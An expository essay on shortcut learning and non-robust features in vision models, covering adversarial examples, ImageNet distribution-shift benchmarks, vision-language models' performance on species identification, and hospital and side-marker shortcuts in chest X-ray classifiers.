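Suppose pictures belong to two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f assigns a number to each picture x. Ilyas and colleagues call the feature useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. They call it robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

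"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether photographs contain non-robust features. The researchers altered each training picture imperceptibly so that an ordinary network read it as some other, randomly chosen class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with a dog marked "cat" and a ship marked "frog". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten categories, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% of the time on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. Networks trained in the normal way scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

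A second version of the experiment makes it unlikely that visible evidence for the new labels had slipped into the pictures. The researchers gave every class one fixed wrong label, so that all the dogs, for example, became cats. A network that learned from what a person can see in those pictures would do worse than chance on normal photographs, but the new networks scored 43.7% and 64.4%. They must have learned from the faint patterns. Because those patterns helped with normal photographs, they must occur there too.

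An example with invented figures for the museum's gold and pyrite shows why such features leave a network open to attack. Photographs of gold contain a faint pattern with an average strength of 0.02, photographs of pyrite have an average of −0.02, and the standard deviation is 0.01 in both. A rule that uses only the pattern is right 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the rough density reading. A feature with value x, means of ±μ and standard deviation σ contributes 2μx/σ² to the log odds, so the best rule gives the pattern a weight of 400 and the density a weight of 2. A typical gold specimen then scores 400 × 0.02 + 2 × 1 = 10 in favour of gold, or odds of about 22,000 to 1.

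If both readings fall by 0.04, the contribution from density drops only from 2 to 1.92, but the contribution from the pattern goes from 8 to −8. It reverses because the change, though tiny by human standards, is twice as large as the pattern itself. The total is now −6.08, so the rule classifies the specimen as pyrite at odds of more than 400 to 1.

The stone is still gold, because being gold does not depend on the pattern. An attacker can therefore alter the pattern without altering what the picture shows. A defining property cannot be altered in this way, because a stone whose atoms had a different number of protons would no longer be gold. A photograph does not show the number of protons, so every visual feature can be manipulated to some extent, but manipulating features such as overall shape requires a change large enough for a person to notice.

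This account also explains why an altered picture that fools one network often fools others. Networks trained separately on similar photographs pick up many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50.

Researchers also reduced the network's weakness to attacks by changing its training data. They rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used, and ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that resisted attacks fairly well. But this method required a resistant network to begin with, and the people who made that network had to specify which changes to a picture should not matter, since this information did not come from the photographs.

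Some researchers doubt that non-robust features are as real as this suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural features, networks should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are fragments of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On that view, the network relies in a brittle way on part of a diagnostic feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for attacks that don't exploit features of the data. Their experiment shows that networks learn predictive patterns that people can't see,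 which is enough to make attacks possible, but it does not show that every attack works this way.

### New tests for ImageNet networks

Conflict pictures and attacks are contrived, so they do not show how often recognition fails in ordinary use. Around 2019, several groups built new test sets for networks trained on ImageNet.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by collecting fresh photographs and following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. Much of the drop turned out to come from how the researchers chose the pictures. They had matched the new set to the old one by how readily human annotators accepted each picture's label, but this measure is noisy with few annotators per picture, so the new pictures were somewhat harder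 than they had seemed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* and found that only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their homes, varying things that photographers usually keep constant. They assigned the room, the camera angle and the object's position, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. On the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, networks' accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points, which is too much for a statistical correction of a few points to explain.

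ImageNet-C damages the picture without changing the object or its surroundings. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and compression, each at five strengths. ResNet-50 correctly identifies about 76% of clean pictures, but averaged about 39% on the damaged ones. The pixelated pictures on which 50 copies of one network scored so differently were damaged in this way.

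The best recent models have recovered most of these losses. Meta's Perception Encoder (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on ImageNet-V2 and 88.2% on ObjectNet, without training on ImageNet's labels. The ObjectNet score is slightly inflated because the model chooses from only 113 categories instead of 1,000, but the 40-point drop has gone. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 made 77% as many errors as AlexNet, the usual baseline, and Meta's DINOv2, from 2023, made 28% as many.

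### What scale changes

These recoveries are the main evidence for the claim that scale closes the gap, and part of that claim is well established. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks and plotted their accuracy on familiar pictures against their accuracy on new test sets such as ImageNet-V2. Nearly all the networks fell close to a single line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in other kinds of image. Engineers who raise the ordinary benchmark score can therefore usually expect a gain on unfamiliar pictures too.

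Most of the networks fell on the line whatever technique their designers had used to make them robust, so they improved under new conditions only as fast as they improved under the old ones. But the line depends on which features help to classify the data. In the museum, replacing the density rule with the best training rule raises accuracy on familiar specimens but lowers it where the backdrops are reversed, so the line would slope downwards. Miller and colleagues also found much weaker correlations for some damaged images and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

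A few models rose above the line, most of them trained on larger and more varied collections. The largest jump came with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet that had the same accuracy on the original test.

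| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, same procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | Angle, position and room | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | Drawings instead of photographs | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, sculptures and so on | 37.7% | 88.9% |

The table has two possible explanations. CLIP may have learned better features that remain when an object's surroundings and surface change. Or the web images it was trained on may include many drawings, toys and awkwardly placed chairs, so it was already familiar with test conditions that were new to ResNet-101.

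In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues varied the size of the training set, the use of captions in training and in testing, the loss function and the mix of training pictures. The mix accounted for nearly all of the gain in robustness. This result fits both explanations, because varied pictures could lead to better features and could also include the test conditions.

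Removing test-like pictures from the training data helps show whether a model can generalise or has simply trained on similar pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did this in two studies, with different results. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), they removed web pictures that were closer to the test pictures than anything in ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained on the rest did worse on some tests but kept most of its advantage, so near-copies of the test pictures are not the main cause of that advantage. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they removed whole styles. Models trained only on photographs did much worse on drawings and paintings, and they concluded that web-scale training largely creates an illusion of generalising to new domains.

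The second result matters more for drawings. A model that had learned what an elephant looks like well enough to recognise a sketch of one would not need to have seen sketches, as children and cave painters show. The features may still be better, though, and CLIP and its relatives do well in the experiments on shape, which are directly relevant. CLIP tolerated shuffled pictures about as well as people did. SigLIP scored more than three times as high on the anagrams as a network with the same design and ImageNet accuracy, although the training data probably contained no anagrams of this kind. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in all the web-trained models they tested.

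Coverage can produce better features, so the two may also be less opposed than the dispute suggests. If one museum puts gold on velvet, another puts pyrite on velvet, and the training set includes equal numbers of specimens from each, the backdrop no longer predicts the mineral. The best rule then uses density alone, and it keeps working in a museum whose backdrops appeared in neither collection. But scale removes only the shortcuts that vary across the collected data. If both museums light their gold more warmly than their pyrite, adding more of their specimens doesn't remove the lighting shortcut.

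Even the web has few pictures of most things. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied rare categories using class activation maps, which mark the regions of a picture that contribute most to the network's answer. The map fell on the fish for tench, which had many training pictures, but shifted to the sea for speedboats, which had few. They then trained one network on 100 categories with equal numbers of pictures and another on the same categories with very few pictures of some. The two networks' maps agreed closely for common categories and much less for rare ones.

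Such maps are only rough evidence of what a network uses, and a poorly trained network could have odd maps for other reasons. The explanation is still plausible, because if a category has only a dozen pictures, they may well all share a setting, which then predicts the label as well as the object does. When the researchers trained the network to produce maps for rare categories that were more like those for common ones, accuracy improved. Scale has therefore removed much of the dependence on background for everyday things, but it helps least with things that few people photograph, which may be the ones a specialist cares about most.

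### Easy questions in late 2026

The strongest current systems are vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, so the exam can measure consistency as well as accuracy.

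The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family of questions. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the best score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the difference between the two measures is arithmetic. A model that errs at random on 3% of questions gets four in a row right only 88.5% of the time, so a lower consistency score doesn't necessarily mean that the small changes between variants caused the errors.

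Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and giving the models longer to reason helped far less with these than with text and symbols. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path, and 23% miscounted objects. Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so perception is over-represented among the errors, though by less than the 73% alone suggests.

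These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because the benchmark was built from questions that earlier models sometimes got wrong. To avoid questions that every model already answers, Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries.

Other tests from the same months gave mixed results. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), the first eight models all got 461 of the 2,876 questions (16.0%) wrong in every one of three runs, including 61.8% of the counting questions. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later, came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max, a weaker model overall, in perceiving colour. On *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about how objects in a scene relate to one another, compared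 with 87.2% for people, although the two answered different subsets of the questions. The researchers could not tell whether scale, data or something else was responsible.

None of these exams directly shows which features a model used. They measure whether answers are right, and most errors on Humanity's First Exam are about the position or number of objects rather than their identity. A model that miscounts the mugs may be taking a shortcut by assuming that mugs steam because they usually do in photographs, but it may instead have missed faint steam or lost track of which mugs it had counted.

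The pattern of errors gives indirect evidence about whether models rely on fixed shortcuts. Given several tries, the five best models reached 100% on Humanity's First Exam. A fixed shortcut would tend to produce the same wrong answer every time, so their occasional failures look more like inconsistent readings of the picture, though some of the successes may be luck. But *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual judgement, found that different models often fail for the same reason. It classified 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, most often a missed decisive cue or a misidentified object, person or role. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80% of the failing models did so for the same reason. Independent errors would not coincide this often, whereas models that had learned similar features from similar data might well fail together.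 To identify those features, researchers would have to change the pictures, for instance by adding steam to one more mug and checking whether the count goes down by one.

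## Can a system that names a species see the traits that distinguish it?

A taxonomist who cannot name a specimen on sight uses an identification key, a series of questions that each narrow the candidates by one diagnostic feature. The questions in a mushroom key may cover the colour of the spores, whether the stem has a ring, and whether it grows out of a sac. The deadly death cap has white spores, a ring and a sac. The edible paddy straw mushroom also has a sac, but its spores are pink and it has no ring. A photograph taken from above shows none of these features. The sac is often underground, and the collector leaves the cap on paper for several hours to see the spore colour.

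Experienced naturalists routinely skip the key and name a specimen by its overall resemblance to ones they have seen before, but they return to the key when two candidates look alike. The reliability of judging by resemblance also depends on which lookalikes live nearby. People who had safely picked straw mushrooms in Southeast Asia have poisoned themselves after moving to places where death caps grow and mistaking them for straw mushrooms.

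### Accuracy from phylum to species

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 18 open-weight vision-language models, which anyone can download, on Bio-VQA, a 2026 benchmark with 1.86 million questions about 217,000 pictures of living things. The models had between 4 and 38 billion parameters and answered each question once, without step-by-step reasoning. The results may not hold for proprietary systems or for models that reason before they answer.

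In one part of the benchmark, models classify an organism, from its phylum down to its scientific name. The table compares them with a baseline that always gives the most common group at each rank, and with BioCLIP 2, a specialist model trained on pictures labelled with their full classification.

| Rank | Fixed answer | Average of 18 models | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 50.0% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
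| Class | 10.0% | 54.5% | 87.4% |
| Family | 6.0% | 38.2% | 77.5% |
| Genus | 3.5% | 24.7% | 69.1% |
| Scientific name | 0.1% | 12.3% | 54.4% |

The phylum score overstates the models' ability. Half the pictures show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, and three models did worse than they would have by answering "Chordata" every time. At the species level, 12.3% is low but far above what a model would score by always giving the same answer, and the best model reached 26.9%. The comparison with BioCLIP 2 isn't quite fair, because BioCLIP 2 was trained on the collection the pictures come from and chooses from a list of names, while the other models had to produce the name themselves.

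Much of the difficulty was in producing a name. The models were right 3.9% of the time when asked for an organism's common name, but 64.5% of the time when given four names to choose from for the same pictures. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but cannot retrieve it. However, the three wrong names came from anywhere in the same taxonomic class. The alternatives to a hummingbird might be an owl, a gull and a duck, so overall resemblance is enough to choose correctly.

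A stricter test takes the wrong answers from the same genus. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, ran this test on the open-weight model InternVL3 with photographs of birds. The model chose the right class 99.8% of the time and the right genus 90.8% of the time. For species within a genus, it scored 61.2% on multiple-choice questions and 62.5% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. One such question is whether a bird is a black-footed or a Laysan albatross. The first is dark nearly all over and the second has a white head and belly, so the answer does not always depend on a small detail.

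Larger models did better on Bio-VQA. When InternVL3 grew from 8 to 38 billion parameters, its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 68.3% for class and from 12.4% to 18.9% for scientific names. Rayeed and colleagues take this as evidence that scale helps mostly at coarse ranks such as class. Class did gain more percentage points, but the proportional gain was larger for scientific names (52%) than for class (37%). In the Qwen3-VL family, the larger model was worse at naming the class but better at giving scientific names.

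### Reading and measuring traits

If a model identified birds the way an identification key does, it would have to read their traits correctly. Yu and colleagues asked InternVL3 about the traits of birds in photographs and gave it every possible value to choose from. It was right about bill length 71% of the time, colours 47% and shapes 31%. It scored 10% on tail shape. The true scores may be somewhat higher, because non-experts labelled the traits and made some mistakes.

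The models in Bio-VQA answered 57% of multiple-choice questions about such traits correctly, but a model can answer correctly without looking at the trait. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that a model may first recognise a cardinal and then answer that its wing is red because cardinals are red. An identification key works in the opposite direction, using traits to find the name.

A model can evidently name many birds without being good at finding the parts that a field guide describes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came second of the 18 models at naming birds but twelfth on questions about the location and visibility of body parts. Molmo2-8B, which its developers trained to point at things in pictures, was the best at identifying a marked body part but only fifteenth at naming the bird. The skills are still related, because across all 18 models, those that classified organisms well also tended to do better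 on the bird questions.

Size is a useful trait for telling beetles apart, and Bio-VQA tests whether models can measure it. The pictures show beetles lying flat beside a scale bar, and the model has to give the length or width of the wing cases. An answer counts as correct if it is within 20% of the true value. Rayeed and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that doesn't use the picture and gives one fixed length and one fixed width for every beetle. The baseline scored 41.0%, and 15 of the 18 models scored lower. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 62.2%.

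Rayeed and colleagues conclude that most of the models recall a typical size instead of reading the scale bar. Their appendix supports a milder conclusion for some models. InternVL3.5-8B scored only 26.3%, but its answers put the beetles in roughly the right order of size, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would be perfect). After the researchers corrected for its consistent error in scale, its score rose to 50.9%, above the baseline. The model evidently distinguished larger beetles from smaller ones but got the scale of the picture wrong. Two other models had rank correlations near zero, so they probably weren't measuring the beetles.

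### Zebras that look alike

Bio-VQA also includes questions about whether two photographs show the same individual animal. Field researchers can tell individual zebras, leopards and whale sharks apart by their pattern of stripes or spots. These questions are a good test of what a model compares, because researchers can choose pairs in which the pattern and the overall appearance suggest different answers.

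Rayeed and colleagues measured overall appearance with DINOv2, Meta's general-purpose image model. In the easy pairs, photographs of the same animal look very similar, often because they were taken seconds apart, and photographs of different animals look very different. In the hard pairs, photographs of different animals look as similar as possible, with similar poses, lighting and backgrounds, while photographs of the same animal look as different as possible. A third set pairs photographs at random.

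Some models answer "yes" to almost everything, so plain accuracy can mislead. The researchers therefore used a measure from signal detection theory. If H is the share of same-animal pairs to which a model answers "yes", and F is the share of different-animal pairs to which it answers "yes", then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A model that answers "yes" equally often to both kinds of pair gets a d′ of zero. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, had a d′ of 0.70 on the random pairs, or about 64% accuracy. On the hard pairs it had −0.60, which would be about 38% for a model with no preference for "yes" or "no".

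Seventeen of the 18 models had a negative d′ on the hard pairs. The eighteenth answered "yes" every time.

Scoring below chance is more informative than scoring at chance. Random guessing gets about half the answers right however the researchers choose the pairs. To score reliably below half, a model must respond to something in the pictures that points to the wrong answer, and the researchers had chosen the pairs so that overall resemblance did this. The size of d′ also stayed much the same while its sign changed. If the models had been unable to see any difference, d′ would have dropped to zero.

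A below-chance score probably doesn't mean that a model has found the right answer and given the opposite. MegaDescriptor, a specialist model for re-identifying animals, cannot do that, because it turns each photograph into a list of numbers and answers "yes" if the two lists are similar enough. Yet on Grevy's zebras, the only species on which the researchers tested it, it was right on 68.3% of the random pairs and 31.7% of the hard ones.

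The models could have given the stripes some weight and still failed on pairs chosen to be this misleading. In the museum example, the best training rule used density but failed when the backdrops were reversed, because it gave the backdrop more weight. The random pairs don't show that the models used the stripes, because a model could do fairly well on those pairs from resemblance alone. DINOv2's similarity score separated random pairs of the same animal from random pairs of different animals better than chance in four of the five species.

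### Knowing a trait in words

Vision-language models are trained on field guides and encyclopedias, and many can list the traits of a species, but using those traits to identify an animal in a photograph is a different skill.

Kim and Ji (2024), in *Finer*, tested whether LLaVA-1.5, an early open-weight model, identified things better from photographs or from written lists of traits. In both cases they told the model the broader group the thing belonged to and asked for the exact category. The model did better with the written traits. This may be partly because the lists came from Wikipedia, which was probably in the language model's training data. But Kim and Ji also found that information was lost inside the model. A simple classifier could tell categories apart better from the image encoder's output than from the same output after the model had converted it for its language component.

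They then asked models to list the most distinctive traits visible in a photograph before naming the species. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4V on iNaturalist photographs from 18.8% to 53.1%. Ordinary prompts to reason step by step raised it only to 20.3%, or 24.4% with worked examples, so the gain probably came from attending to the traits and not just from writing more. GPT-4V could apply much more of what it knew than its direct answers showed. The same instruction did not help LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP. These models are old, but the results suggest that the models tested on Bio-VQA, which answered without any reasoning, may be able to score higher.

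Yu and colleagues asked models that can both read and produce pictures to draw particular bird species. They then checked whether a simple classifier, working from each model's own image features, could identify the drawings. For UniWorld-V1, the classifier identified 86.0% of real photographs but 64.9% of the drawings, and for Bagel it identified 82.4% and 36.6%. The drawings often lacked the marks that define the species. Poor drawing ability may explain some of this gap. But the models evidently lacked a reliable link from a species' name to its appearance, even though they had features that separate the species in photographs.

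*TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on photographs of insects, about half of them rare or possibly undescribed species from Central and South America. On familiar species, several models scored above 90 out of 100 at naming the order, such as beetles or moths, but none scored above 3 at naming the species. An entomologist then examined about 20 pictures together with the models' explanations and sorted the errors into five types.

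| Type of error | What the model did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological hallucination | Cited a trait that the picture does not show | A moth's coiled tongue and hearing organs |
| Speculative inference | Relied on behaviour or ecology that no photograph could establish | Mimicry of bird droppings |
| Misguided justification | Cited a real trait that many groups share | Yellowish colour, resting posture and faint stripes as evidence for one genus |
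| Style over substance | Relied on a general impression | Narrow wings and a snout-like face as evidence for one family of moths |
| Taxonomic overreach | Named a species without enough evidence | A moth that lives more than 1,000 km further north |

Moths do have coiled tongues, so in the first kind of error the model stated a general fact about moths as if it had observed it in this one. In another case, a model correctly identified a bug's order and family from its mouthparts and hind legs. It then chose the genus *Leptoglossus* and cited the lack of a zigzag pattern on the wings as support, but the entomologist counted this as evidence against that genus.

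The review can't show how common these errors are, because Chiranjeevi and colleagues picked pictures on which a model had gone further than the expert would. A model's written explanation is also weak evidence of how it reached its answer. The model might identify a moth by a good feature and then justify the name with a textbook phrase.

Models can do better when someone gives them the traits. Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025), in *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, showed a model a photograph with five written descriptions and asked which fitted best. The model then compared its choice with four new descriptions, and repeated this until it had considered every category. For a set of 200 bird species, this takes 50 rounds. The method beat the previous best one on birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and food. It needed good descriptions, so the researchers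 rewrote the existing ones, many of which mentioned traits that the pictures didn't show or left out the ones that mattered.

### When a photograph is not enough

Willow and alder flycatchers look so similar that birdwatchers tell them apart by song. A person who knows this will decline to name the species from a photograph alone, however sharp. In *RealBirdID*, Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do the same. They collected 3,253 photographs that contributors to iNaturalist could identify only to genus or above, because the bird's song was needed, the angle was wrong or the picture was poor. They also collected 31,885 photographs with an agreed species, covering 3,442 species in all.

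On the photographs with an agreed species, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right one 12.7% of the time and GPT-5 10.4%, both with minimal reasoning. They got the genus right 52.8% and 45.6% of the time. The original BioCLIP, a much smaller specialist model, scored 17.0% for species. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are proprietary, so the weakness at species level is not confined to open-weight models, but both date from 2025 and the strongest current models may do much better. The task was also harder than a birdwatcher's, because the models were not given the location of each photograph. Using range maps to rule out birds that do not live in the area raised the average score on a combined measure of accuracy and precision from 57.2 to 88.1 out of 100.

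Range maps helped models much less in telling which photographs could not be identified. Lawrence and colleagues scored this by how well a model's uncertainty separated those photographs from the identifiable ones. Sixteen models scored between 39 and 53, where abstaining at random would give 50. The researchers examined some models' explanations for declining to answer. These models usually cited the picture's quality or angle and almost never mentioned the missing song, even when that was why the photograph could not be identified. To mention it, a model has to know something about the genus that the picture does not show.

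Frequent refusals are not a sign of this knowledge either. In *TerraIncognita*, three models tied for the best score, 87.8%, on the rare insects, for which the right response was usually "unknown". But they also named a species for at most 5% of the familiar insects, so they were refusing almost everything.

Wildlife cameras make identification harder because many of their pictures are dark or blurred, or show only part of the animal. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026), in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, tested BioCLIP and four vision-language models small enough to run on a device in the field. All five were less accurate on wildlife-camera pictures of 96 species than on clear iNaturalist photographs, by 9.6 to 26.6 percentage points depending on the model and the test.

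Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to animals being hard to see in the pictures, not to a special difficulty with fine distinctions, because accuracy fell for genus and family as well as for species. BioCLIP's accuracy fell by 18.0 points and that of the best other model by 22.3, a difference that could be due to chance. If poor visibility explains the drop, it provides little evidence about whether models use the wrong traits, since a taxonomist also needs to see the animal. But a model that relied on the surroundings would also lose accuracy at every rank. In the earlier study of wildlife cameras, models made more than twice as many errors at new sites as at familiar ones, even though all the pictures came from wildlife cameras. Zhou and colleagues did not have experts identify the same pictures, which would have shown how much could still be made out.

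The models failed on the hardest species for different reasons. They identified mule deer correctly only 3.1% of the time and tended to confuse them with a close relative. Hunters tell the two apart by the tail and the way the antlers fork, which a dark picture can easily hide. The aardvark has no such lookalike, yet the models recognised it only 17.1% of the time, and their wrong answers were scattered among unrelated animals.

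## Does a correct reading of an X-ray show that the model saw the disease?

Healthy lungs look dark in a chest X-ray because they are full of air. Pneumonia fills some of the air spaces with fluid and cells, which appear as a pale patch. A partly collapsed lung or fluid from a failing heart can look much the same, so doctors also consider the patient's symptoms before diagnosing pneumonia. A model that correctly reports pneumonia may have detected the patch. It may instead have used some other part of the image or, if it also reads text, the wording of the question.

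### Hospitals, scanners and side markers

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a hospital network in Indiana. They scored their neural networks by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

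A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that used only an X-ray's hospital of origin had an AUC of 0.861 on the Mount Sinai and NIH test. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia X-rays in the pooled collection, and NIH supplied 80% of the others. If every Mount Sinai X-ray is therefore given a higher score than every NIH one, the pneumonia X-ray scores higher in 73% of pairs made up of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. It scores lower in 2% of pairs and ties in the rest.

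Within a single hospital, where this rule is useless, the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It distinguished sick patients from healthy ones about as well in Indiana as at those two hospitals. The mixed test set probably inflated the 0.931, because recognising the hospital helped a great deal there. The Indiana score is also imprecise, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

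A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and NIH. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Most other regions of the picture were also enough to identify the hospital, perhaps because of differences in image processing.

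Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helped predict pneumonia, partly because the hospitals' patients differed. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The labels also differed, because Mount Sinai's counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Within Mount Sinai, the department where an X-ray was taken was a similar cue. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two used scanners from different makers, and a network told their portable X-rays apart without error on all 6,254 test images.

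To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, in which 5% had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The network had learned to use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

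The first COVID-19 detectors could use an even stronger shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published systems. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from NIH. Any consistent difference between these sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

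Heat maps of the regions that influenced the networks often highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. Because these maps are only rough evidence, DeGrave and colleagues also edited the X-rays. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the one that received the marker typical of positive cases. The effect was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients' positioning differed between the two sources.

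The networks may also have used real signs of disease, since some heat maps highlighted the lungs. Better data collection can also remove some of the shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that the diagnosis could be predicted from sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. But better collection is no guarantee, because DeGrave and colleagues found a similar drop in performance when they trained on the Valencia X-rays and tested on the others. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason reviewers found so few clinically viable models a year into the pandemic.

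Some shortcuts work in every hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or air leaking into the space around a lung, with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well on X-rays from any hospital and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

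### Answering without the image

Vision-language models receive a question along with the picture, and the question alone can be enough to get the answer right. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with the pictures and videos removed. They did not tell the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy.

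The share of accuracy a model keeps without images includes lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 beat that by 45.5 points with the images and 23.9 points without them, so it kept about 52% of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for a test of visual understanding.

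These results are mainly evidence about the benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues showed this most clearly with a text-only language model of 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not practised on thousands of questions from the same source, so this was not a fair comparison of skill in radiology. But the small model never received an X-ray, so a high score on ReXVQA cannot by itself show that a model can read one.

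The researchers then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23% of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 61.5% on the full set and 15.4% on the remaining questions. Three models guessing independently at random would have eliminated 49% of the questions, compared with the 77% actually removed, so removal doesn't show that a question gives away its answer. The filter also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

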